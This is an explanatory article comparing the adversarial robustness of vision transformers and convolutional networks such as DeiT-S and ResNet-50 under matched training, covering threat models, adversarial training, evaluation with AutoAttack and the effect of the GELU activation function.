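# Are transformers or convolutional networks more adversarially robust when both are trained alike?

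## What is being compared, and what does it mean to match the training?

Convolutional neural networks and vision transformers are the two main families of image classifiers. A convolutional network passes small learned filters over an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. An attacker can make either kind of network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a network is adversarially robust to the extent that it still classifies images correctly under such attacks.

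Researchers have disputed since 2021 whether transformers or convolutional networks are more adversarially robust. The dispute is hard to settle because the two usually differ in training procedure as well as in their layers, and the procedure has a large effect on robustness. The more informative studies therefore retrain both under matched conditions, mostly on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

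### Adversarial examples and threat models

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, formally define adversarial examples. For an image x that the network classifies correctly, the threat model is the set of all valid images within distance ε of x, under a chosen measure of distance between images. The number ε is the radius of the threat model. An adversarial example is any image in that set that the network puts in another class.

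The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. An ImageNet picture usually enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single number. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

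Most ImageNet work uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most four steps, or about 1.6% of the range. The change is hard to see, but the attacker may alter all 150,528 values at once and choose whether to raise or lower each one. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues found that this was enough to reduce the accuracy of a normally trained transformer and a normally trained convolutional network from about 77% to zero.

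For the other two distances, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses a radius of 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1. The three limits allow very different perturbations. Changing every colour value by the full 4/255 that the ℓ∞ limit allows gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 length of about 2,360, far outside the other two limits. An ℓ2 radius of 2 allows four colour values to switch from 0 to 1, and an ℓ1 radius of 75 allows 75 of them to, but the ℓ∞ limit forbids both changes. A network can therefore resist small changes spread across the whole image and still fail against large changes to a few values.

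### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: at every step, the training program generates fresh adversarial examples against the current network and trains on those. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

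Here θ stands for the network's weights, x and y for an image and its correct label, 𝒟 for the distribution they come from, δ for the perturbation, and S for the perturbations the threat model allows. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most (the inner maximization), and the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation (the outer minimization).

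Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). For ℓ∞ its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attack computes how a small change in each colour value would affect the loss and keeps only the sign of that effect. It then moves each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π clips each value to within ε of its original. PGD-k repeats these steps k times, often starting from a random point inside the allowed set. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

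Each attack step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more, so an epoch (one pass over the training images) with k attack steps takes about as much computation as k + 1 ordinary epochs. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), earlier multi-step efforts on ImageNet needed clusters of graphics processors far larger than most organizations could access.

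In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that one-step adversarial training, which takes less compute than PGD training, works if the step begins at a random point. They used it to train an ImageNet network in 12 hours to 43% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. They described the method as equal to PGD training, which slightly overstates their results. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, their best one-step network kept 46.06% accuracy under attack, against 50.69% for a network trained with seven steps on a similarly accelerated schedule. Without the random start, or with too large a step, the CIFAR-10 networks ended at 0% accuracy under PGD, a failure of one-step training that they named catastrophic overfitting.

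ImageNet studies have since settled on one to three attack steps. Extra steps usually raise robust accuracy only slightly. When Singh and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network for 50 epochs, its robust accuracy was 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. In a longer run, going from two steps to three added 0.7 points. Larger networks can be more sensitive to the number of steps. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) got 43.78% from the largest version of a transformer named XCiT with one step and 47.60% with two. A comparison is therefore not quite matched if one network is trained with more attack steps than the other, even if both are trained for the same number of epochs.

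### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attack alters each image to cause an error. When an attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overstates it.

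Plain PGD can be weak for technical reasons. Croce and Hein point to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, yet it can leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Their answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

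- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

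An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran them on more than 50 published networks, and in all but two cases robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 networks, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The gradient-free attack is partly a safeguard against misleading gradients. On an XCiT network, Debenedetti and colleagues found that it did not fool the network on any image that had survived the other attacks.

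The choice of attack can also change which model appears more robust. Debenedetti and colleagues compared their large and medium-sized one-step XCiTs. The large network had higher accuracy under PGD-10 (52.22% versus 51.50%) but lower accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's four components (46.14% versus 47.58%).

A robustness figure needs a stated attack radius because the same network can have very different robust accuracies at different radii. Singh and colleagues trained their largest convolutional network at a radius of 4/255. Its clean accuracy is 75.9%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

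### The two networks

Most matched comparisons start from ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which remains the default convolutional network in much of the literature. It starts with one layer of 7 × 7 filters, followed by 16 blocks. Each block applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1 filters in turn and adds the result to its input through a shortcut connection. A 3 × 3 filter combines only neighbouring positions, so the network combines information from the whole image gradually, as its internal grid shrinks from 56 × 56 positions to 7 × 7.

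DeiT-S comes from Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, who showed that a vision transformer can do well on ImageNet without a much larger private dataset. It cuts the image into 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers. It adds one further vector that will carry the class prediction. Twelve identical blocks then process the sequence, each with a self-attention layer followed by two ordinary linear layers. Self-attention computes

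$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\big)\,V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are three different linear projections of the patch vectors and d is the length of the rows of Q and K. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each patch is to each other patch, and the softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging the rows of V. Six such attention operations run in parallel in every block. A patch in one corner can thus influence a patch in the opposite corner in the very first block, which no 3 × 3 filter can manage.

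ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are close in size. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, list 25.6 million parameters and 4.1 billion operations per image for ResNet-50, against 22.0 million and 4.6 billion for DeiT-S. On the same graphics processor, ResNet-50 handled about 2,540 images per second and DeiT-S about 1,760, but DeiT-S needed less memory.

Apart from filters and attention, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S have two smaller differences, in normalization and activation function. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which rescales internal values with statistics from the whole batch of training images, while DeiT-S uses layer normalization, which rescales each patch vector on its own. ResNet-50 uses the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

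### The two recipes

A recipe is every training choice other than the architecture. For normal training, it covers the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, the number of epochs, the batch size, the augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and the regularization (measures against overfitting). Adversarial training adds the attack's radius, type and number of steps. The starting weights also matter more in adversarial training, as does any warm-up in which the radius or the augmentation grows over the first epochs.

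The table sets out the two standard recipes for normal training, with the convolutional one in the form that the PyTorch software library uses.

| Setting | Usual convolutional recipe | DeiT recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum 0.9 | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Schedule | division by 10 every 30 epochs | 5 warm-up epochs, then cosine decay |
| Epochs | 90 | 300 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |
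| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Augmentation | random crops and flips | crops and flips, RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix, random erasing |
| Other regularization | none | label smoothing, stochastic depth, repeated augmentation |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to all weights, whereas AdamW adapts the rate to each weight. RandAugment applies random distortions, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Stochastic depth skips random layers during training.

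Both recipes are still in use. The ResNet-50 runs in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use SGD with momentum 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1, and crops and flips, though with a cosine schedule. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) describes AdamW with cosine decay, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix as the standard DeiT-style setup.

The recipes differ because the networks respond differently to the same settings. When Touvron and colleagues swapped AdamW for SGD, the accuracy of the larger DeiT-B fell from 81.8% to 74.5%. They kept the other settings fixed and warned that these might be suboptimal, so part of the drop may come from a poorly chosen learning rate. Bai and colleagues found that ResNet-50 did slightly better with SGD (77.4%) than with AdamW (76.4%) on the same cosine schedule. Touvron and colleagues also found that transformers need heavy augmentation on a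 dataset of this size, which they attribute to transformers lacking built-in assumptions about images like those convolution provides.

### Two ways to match

Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as a function f(A, T) of the architecture A and the training recipe T, plus noise. This gives two ways to compare architectures A₁ and A₂. A shared-recipe comparison uses the same T for both, setting f(A₁, T) against f(A₂, T). A best-recipe comparison uses the T that gives each network its highest accuracy, within the same data and budget.

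These can disagree even without any attack. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50, named A2, and another for DeiT-S, named T2, then trained both networks with each. ResNet-50 was more accurate under A2 (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate under T2 (80.4% to 79.2%). Both networks had the same recipe in each comparison, but the results favoured the network the recipe was tuned for. If each network gets its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a percentage point.

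So a shared recipe can favor the architecture it was developed for, and in adversarial training the other architecture may fail to train at all. Debenedetti and colleagues used the DeiT recipe, which has heavy augmentation and low weight decay, to train both DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network from 2022. DeiT-S reached 32.70% robust accuracy, while ConvNeXt-T reached 0.08%. The ConvNeXt-T training run collapsed, so we can learn very little from its result about how robust convolutional networks can be.

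Best-recipe comparisons avoid this problem but introduce another. Nobody knows the optimal recipe, so researchers compare the best ones they have found so far, which depend on how hard they looked. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a small XCiT trained with the DeiT-style recipe reached 28.70% robust accuracy, well below the 35.51% that Bai and colleagues had reported for a ResNet-50 with GELU. After 32 trial runs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same XCiT reached 41.78% with a new recipe. The ResNet-50 figure came from the earlier paper and had no comparable search behind it, so some of the reversal comes from tuning only the XCiT.

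A shared-recipe test shows the effect of changing only the network. A best-recipe test is more relevant to a developer choosing a network to build on, provided that similar effort went into both recipes. The most informative design is probably the grid that Wightman and colleagues used, with both networks trained under both recipes, because it shows whether the winner depends on the recipe.

Matching the training also requires deciding whether the activation function belongs to the architecture or the training recipe. Bai and colleagues found that after adversarial training, ResNet-50 is less robust than DeiT-S when it uses ReLU but matches it when it uses GELU. They present the swap as borrowing from the transformer's training recipe, and on that reading the two families are equally robust. But an activation function stays in the network after training and affects every prediction, which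 is a good reason to call it architecture. On that reading, the original 2015 ResNet-50 is less robust than DeiT-S, and only a modified version matches it. The first reading seems better for comparing convolution with attention, since GELU adds no weights and works equally well with either. Someone deciding whether to keep an existing ResNet-50 with ReLU would have reason to prefer the second.

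## Why did the first comparisons favour transformers?

Researchers began comparing the robustness of transformers and convolutional networks in 2021, soon after the first vision transformers appeared. The best-known studies used networks that other teams had trained and published. This took little compute and allowed the studies to cover many networks, but the transformers usually differed from the convolutional networks in size, training data and training recipe as well as architecture. The networks had also been trained without any defence against attack, so differences between them showed up only under very small perturbations.

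### The early verdicts

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked more than 20 public ImageNet networks on 1,000 test images. At a radius of 0.001, with colour values running from 0 to 1, the transformer ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best purely convolutional network, VGG16, kept 16.7%. Despite its name, ViT-S/16 is larger than DeiT-S, with 49 million parameters. Shao and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust, and suggested that they rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns such as edges and lines, which would explain the difference.

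To test that explanation, they filtered PGD perturbations to keep only the coarse patterns or only the fine ones. With only the fine patterns, at a radius of 0.01, the transformer ViT-B/16 had 33.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 variant had 3.3%. With only the coarse patterns, the ResNet-50 variant was slightly more accurate, with 59.0% against the transformer's 55.8%. So the transformer's advantage does seem to lie in its resistance to fine patterns. But we can't tell from this test whether that resistance comes from attention or from training, since the two networks differed in both.

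In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) mainly claimed that transformers with enough pretraining are at least as robust as ResNets to a broad range of image changes, such as noise and blur. For adversarial perturbations, they described the two kinds of network as "equally vulnerable" to PGD. Bai and colleagues later overstated the study's findings by citing it, alongside Shao and colleagues' study, as concluding that transformers resist adversarial attacks better.

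The PGD results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues depended on the pretraining data. When both networks were trained only on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 kept 14.3% accuracy at a radius of 1/255 and a ResNet-101 kept 2.0%. With pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k the two were level, and with pretraining on 300 million images the ResNet kept 8.1% and the ViT 5.4%. The attack was fairly weak because it took eight steps of one eighth of a grey level, so a colour value reached the edge of the allowed range only if every step moved it in the same direction. A stronger attack would probably have lowered all of these figures.

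Other groups' results mostly favoured transformers. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) tested 1,000 ImageNet images and found both pure transformers and hybrids with convolutional parts more robust than convolutional networks. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) also found transformers more robust. At a radius of 0.3/255, its 20-step PGD attack succeeded on 86.3% of images against ResNet-50 and 68.3% against a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone. The paper acknowledged that factors other than architecture might matter, and that using public networks made it nearly impossible to rule them out.

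Benz and colleagues also proposed an explanation other than fine patterns. A convolutional filter responds to a pattern wherever it appears, so an attacker can repeat the same small pattern all over the image. They trained three small networks on just two images to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. The perturbation that fooled the convolutional network had stripes across the whole picture, while the one that fooled a fully connected network had mainly a single stripe in the centre. They called the link between this experiment and real networks vague.

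Not every early comparison favoured transformers. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) ran six attacks and found individual transformers just as vulnerable as convolutional networks when the attacker knows the network's weights.

### Differences in size, data and recipe

Bai and colleagues called the early comparisons unfair. They pointed out that a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters had been compared with a ViT-B with about 86 million, and that the training data, number of epochs and augmentation differed too. In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues defended the use of public networks. They argued that the designers of each network had tuned it separately, and that a common setting could favour some networks over others.

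This is a reasonable argument for a best-recipe comparison, but such a comparison also needs equal data and a similar budget, which these networks did not have. Their designers had also tuned them mainly for clean accuracy, and the recipe that gives the best clean accuracy may not give the best robustness.

Shao and colleagues tested enough networks to give some idea of how much each difference matters. The table shows some of their AutoAttack results, in percent.

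| Network | Parameters | Extra pretraining images | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 49M | 14M | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87M | 14M | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 87M | none | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-S | 22M | none | 77.7 | 30.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 87M | none | 81.3 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
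| DeiT-B, distilled | 87M | none | 81.8 | 42.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | 50M | none | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 25M | none | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 26M | 940M | 81.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 | 138M | none | 71.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The compared models differed in size, but that probably doesn't explain much of the transformers' lead. ViT-B/16 is larger but less robust than ViT-S/16, as is DeiT-B compared with DeiT-S. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be more robust, but the ResNet was the larger network in three of their four pairings. With ImageNet training alone, the transformer was still more robust in all four. In one pair, a transformer with 86 million parameters kept 17.2% accuracy, while a ResNet with 207 million kept 4.8%.

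**Pretraining data.** Several of the transformers were pretrained on 14 million additional images. This is a flaw in the comparison, but not an obvious cause of the result. The ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million additional images was less robust than the variant with none, and in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests, the transformers' lead disappeared with more data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of data, because the pretrained networks also had different training recipes.

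The standard training recipes for transformers and convolutional networks differ in number of epochs and in augmentation, and none of the early studies varied these settings one at a time. Bai and colleagues trained a DeiT-S for 100 epochs instead of the usual 300 and left out some of the regularization. It kept 22.1% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.001, while the public DeiT-S that Shao and colleagues attacked kept 30.2%. The public model's longer training and heavier regularization may explain the difference, though the two groups also used different test images.

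The evidence is strongest for other parts of the training recipe, because the table includes pairs of nearly identical networks that were trained differently. Distillation, which trains a network partly to imitate another one, in this case a convolutional network, raised the robust accuracy of DeiT-B from 20.4% to 42.7%. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. A ViT-B/16 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary version, although the ordinary version also had extra pretraining. Both differences are larger than the 17-point gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 variant.

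Not all transformers did well, either. Swin-S, which restricts attention to local windows, kept only 7.9%, less than the ResNet-50 variant. The ranking depended on the attack, since Swin-S led by 40.0% to 28.2% under 40-step PGD at the same radius. Shao and colleagues also found that adding convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 lowered its robust accuracy from 39.8% to 27.7%. They took these results as evidence that local processing harms robustness. That may be right, but the networks' training differed too much for these comparisons to establish it.

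The gap between the two families shrinks as the comparison becomes more even. ViT-S/16 beat the ResNet-50 variant by 34.9 points. DeiT-S, which had no extra data and is close to that ResNet in size and clean accuracy, beat it by 17.0. Bai and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs each, and the models reached clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8%, a gap of 4.3 points.

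Even this last comparison was not fully matched, because each network was trained with its family's usual optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation. Given how much distillation alone changed DeiT-B, these differences could easily produce a 4.3-point gap in either direction.

### The attack radius

A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. If an attacker saved the altered picture in that format, rounding would restore every original colour value and undo the attack. The usual radius of 4/255, at which both of Bai and colleagues' networks fell to 0%, is almost 16 times as large.

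The lead had disappeared well before that point. In the table, ViT-S/16's accuracy drops from 48.1% at 0.001 to 6.0% at 0.003, and at 0.01 no network keeps more than 0.1%. Benz and colleagues found the same with PGD. At 1/255, their attack fooled the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone on 96.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 99.5%. At 3/255, the rates were 99.5% and 100%.

They also measured how large a perturbation the attacker needs. An attack that searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation needed one of length 0.408 against that ViT-B/16 and 0.371 against ResNet-50. The perturbation had to be about 10% larger for the transformer, but the usual ℓ2 radius on ImageNet is 2, roughly five times the size that fooled either network.

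At very small radii, clean accuracy also strongly affects the ranking. Benz and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success for the attacker, including images the network got wrong without an attack. At 0.1/255, a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet looked less robust than ResNet-50, misclassifying 44.9% of images against 35.8%. But the ViT also misclassified 20.8% of the unmodified images, compared with 7.0% for ResNet-50. At 0.3/255 the order reversed, with the ViT misclassifying 77.0% and ResNet-50 86.3%.

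A lead at a tiny radius therefore shows only that one undefended network fails at a slightly larger perturbation than another. It is little evidence of which would be more robust at 4/255 after adversarial training, because that training produces different weights and may suit one architecture better than the other. Shao and colleagues compared the two architectures before and after adversarial training in a small experiment on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, their transformer beat a large convolutional network, WideResNet-34-10, by 62.4% to 59.2% under PGD-10 at a radius of 0.003. They then adversarially trained both for 20 epochs at 8/255, and under AutoAttack the best versions scored 49.2% and 49.3%. The transformer lost its lead in robust accuracy despite being pretrained on ImageNet, though the training run was short.

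### An aligned comparison that still favoured transformers

The best evidence for the early conclusion that transformers are more robust comes from the *RobustART* benchmark. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) aligned the training of 49 architectures and still ranked transformers above convolutional networks on adversarial noise. This result is harder to dismiss than a comparison of downloaded networks, because the main objection to the earlier results is that the networks were trained differently, and a ranking of 49 architectures doesn't depend on one unusual network.

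Training both networks alike does not necessarily make the comparison neutral, however. Wightman and colleagues' tests of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S showed that the choice of a common recipe can decide which network wins. Normally trained networks also have almost no accuracy left at a radius of 4/255, so a ranking of them can only reflect accuracy under smaller perturbations. Measuring defence at the usual radius requires comparing networks after adversarial training.

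Only a fairly narrow version of the early claim survives. Without adversarial training, plain transformers such as ViT and DeiT often keep more accuracy than ResNets under perturbations of less than about one grey level. *RobustART* makes it less likely that mismatched training explains all of this advantage. The advantage matters very little for security, because an attacker who can change each colour value by a quarter of a grey level can usually change it by four levels.

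## What happened when ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were both adversarially trained?

Since neither network kept any accuracy against attacks of radius 4/255 after normal training, Bai and colleagues adversarially trained both on ImageNet. Both runs lasted 100 epochs and used one-step PGD with a radius of 4/255 as the training attack. They started with each family's usual settings for the rest of the recipe. ResNet-50 used SGD, a learning rate that fell in steps, and no heavy augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW, a cosine schedule, and heavy augmentation.

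### Collapse and augmentation warm-up

ResNet-50 trained normally with these settings, but DeiT-S's training collapsed, leaving it with about 4% accuracy under PGD-5, a fairly weak attack. Bai and colleagues concluded that DeiT-S could not learn from heavy augmentation combined with adversarial attacks. Augmentation distorts and blends the training images, which already makes them harder to classify, and the attack then changes each image further to raise the loss.

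To prevent the collapse, they strengthened the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion setting from 1 to 9. With this warm-up, DeiT-S reached about 44% accuracy under PGD-5. It trained for the remaining 90 epochs with the same full-strength augmentation as in the collapsed run, so the augmented images seem to have been too hard only for a network at the start of its training.

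Bai and colleagues also trained DeiT-S with the convolutional recipe, which uses SGD, the stepped learning rate and no heavy augmentation. This prevented the collapse too, but the network was less accurate than one trained using the transformer recipe with warm-up. Clean accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 40.3% to 31.9%.

They attributed the drop to transformers overfitting without heavy augmentation and to SGD training them poorly, because the gradients in their attention layers vary widely in size, which AdamW can compensate for. Both reasons are plausible, but the optimizer, schedule and augmentation all changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

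The transformer recipe was no better for ResNet-50. Switching its optimizer to AdamW made adversarial training collapse. With heavy augmentation, training was very unstable and sometimes collapsed completely. The paper does not report trying ResNet-50 with the warm-up that had solved much the same problem for DeiT-S.

The failure with AdamW turned out to be avoidable. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with AdamW for 100 epochs without a collapse. On 1,000 test images its robust accuracy was 36.7%, exactly what the best ResNet-50 from the earlier study scored on the same images. Their run differed from the failed one in several ways:

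- The learning rate rose gradually over the first ten epochs.
- The network started from normally trained weights.
- The training attack took two steps.
- The activation function was GELU, whereas the failed run probably still used ReLU.

Any of these might have prevented the collapse, and Croce and Hein did not test them separately. Their result does show that ResNet-50 can be adversarially trained with AdamW.

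### The swap from ReLU to GELU

DeiT-S was clearly more robust than the standard ResNet-50 when each network was trained with the recipe that worked for it. Bai and colleagues then changed only ResNet-50's activation function, from ReLU to the GELU that DeiT-S uses. The table gives their results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in percent, with all attacks at 4/255.

| Attack | ResNet-50 with ReLU | ResNet-50 with GELU | DeiT-S (GELU) |
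|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean accuracy) | 66.77 | 67.38 | 66.50 |
| PGD-5 | 38.70 | 44.01 | 43.95 |
| PGD-10 | 34.19 | 40.98 | 41.03 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47 | 40.28 | 40.34 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26 | 40.27 | 40.32 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41 | 35.51 | 35.50 |

GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points and erased the transformer's lead. The remaining difference of 0.01 points is five images out of 50,000. The two networks are also within 0.06 points of each other under every version of PGD, and ResNet-50 has slightly higher clean accuracy.

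GELU seems to have made the network more robust, not just harder to attack with gradients. The gain from GELU was 8.0 points under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack, which is stronger and includes an attack that uses no gradients. If GELU had only made gradient-based attacks less effective, its advantage should have shrunk under AutoAttack.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that the transformer's original lead came entirely from its activation function, because Bai and colleagues report no DeiT-S with ReLU. If a DeiT-S with ReLU also lost eight or nine points, the activation function would explain the lead well. But it might lose much less, because ResNet-50 applies its activation function 49 times when classifying an image, while DeiT-S applies GELU only 12 times, once per block. In that case, the transformer would have a real advantage over ResNet-50 when both used ReLU.

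### Why a smooth activation function helps

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of zero. GELU and its slope are

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(x) = \Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The slope of GELU is 1/2 at zero and changes gradually on both sides.

These slopes matter more in adversarial training than in normal training because they affect two gradients of the loss: the attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, and the optimizer uses the gradient with respect to the weights. A one-step attack computes its gradient once and then takes one large step. If that step pushes many internal values across zero, their ReLU slopes switch between 0 and 1, and the gradient from the starting point poorly predicts where the loss is highest.

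Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured the two effects separately. They trained ResNet-50 in almost the same way as the later comparison with DeiT-S, using 100 epochs of SGD and one-step PGD at 4/255. The network always computed its outputs with ReLU. For the gradients, however, they could substitute the slope of a smooth curve that closely follows ReLU:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{10}\log\!\left(1 + e^{10x}\right)$$

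They used the smooth slope in the attack, in the weight updates, or in both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Smooth slope used in | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| the weight updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Better weight updates raised robustness more than a better attack did, and they improved clean accuracy too. The network fit its training examples better, with training loss falling from 2.71 to 2.59. The smoother attack made the training examples harder, which raised robustness but slightly lowered clean accuracy. To check that the examples were harder, Xie and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 with one-step PGD. Its accuracy was 16.9% when the attack used ReLU's own slope and 12.9% when it used the smooth one.

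When they also used the smooth curve to compute the network's outputs, robust accuracy rose again, to 38.7%. Other smooth functions did better, and the best, SiLU, reached 42.3%. SiLU multiplies x by a sigmoid of x and looks much like GELU. A ResNet-152 with ReLU, which has three times as many layers, reached 39.4%.

Extra computation did not make up for ReLU's poor gradients. Training with a two-step attack raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and doubling the training to 200 epochs lowered it by 1.8 points.

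Smooth functions such as GELU also differ from ReLU in giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs, and this might have caused the improvement instead of smoothness. Xie and colleagues tested this with a function that is zero for all negative inputs, like ReLU, but has no jump in its slope. ResNet-50 reached 40.3% with it, so most of the gain does not depend on non-zero outputs for negative inputs.

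They found further support in ELU, an activation function with a setting, α, that controls its shape for negative inputs. ELU is smooth only when α is 1. Robust accuracy was 41.1% at that value and 33.2% at α = 2, where the slope jumps from 2 to 1 at zero. With a variant that stays smooth for every α, robust accuracy fell by only half a percentage point over the same range.

This is good evidence that smoothness itself helps a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet. The benefit depends on the rest of the setup. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller ResNet-18, Xie and colleagues found that GELU added only 0.7 points under AutoAttack, while SiLU and ELU reduced robustness significantly. They suspected that the training settings were wrong for these two functions.

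The gain from GELU can be much smaller, even on ImageNet. Croce and Hein adversarially trained ResNet-50 for only 16 epochs with AdamW, starting from normally trained weights. Changing ReLU to GELU raised its robust accuracy from 28.1% to 29.6%, or 15 more images out of the 1,000 they tested. The nine-point gain that produced the tie with DeiT-S therefore depends on the training recipe, and ResNet-50 might have been less robust than DeiT-S under a different one.

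### What the comparison held equal

Bai and colleagues call their setup "unified", and it was much better matched than earlier comparisons, but the two networks that tied were trained quite differently.

| Setting | ResNet-50 with GELU | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet only | ImageNet only |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Training attack | one-step PGD, 4/255 | one-step PGD, 4/255 |
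| Parameters | about 25 million | about 22 million |
| Activation function | GELU | GELU |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Schedule | tenfold drops at epochs 30, 60 and 90 | cosine decay |
| Heavy augmentation | none | RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, with warm-up |

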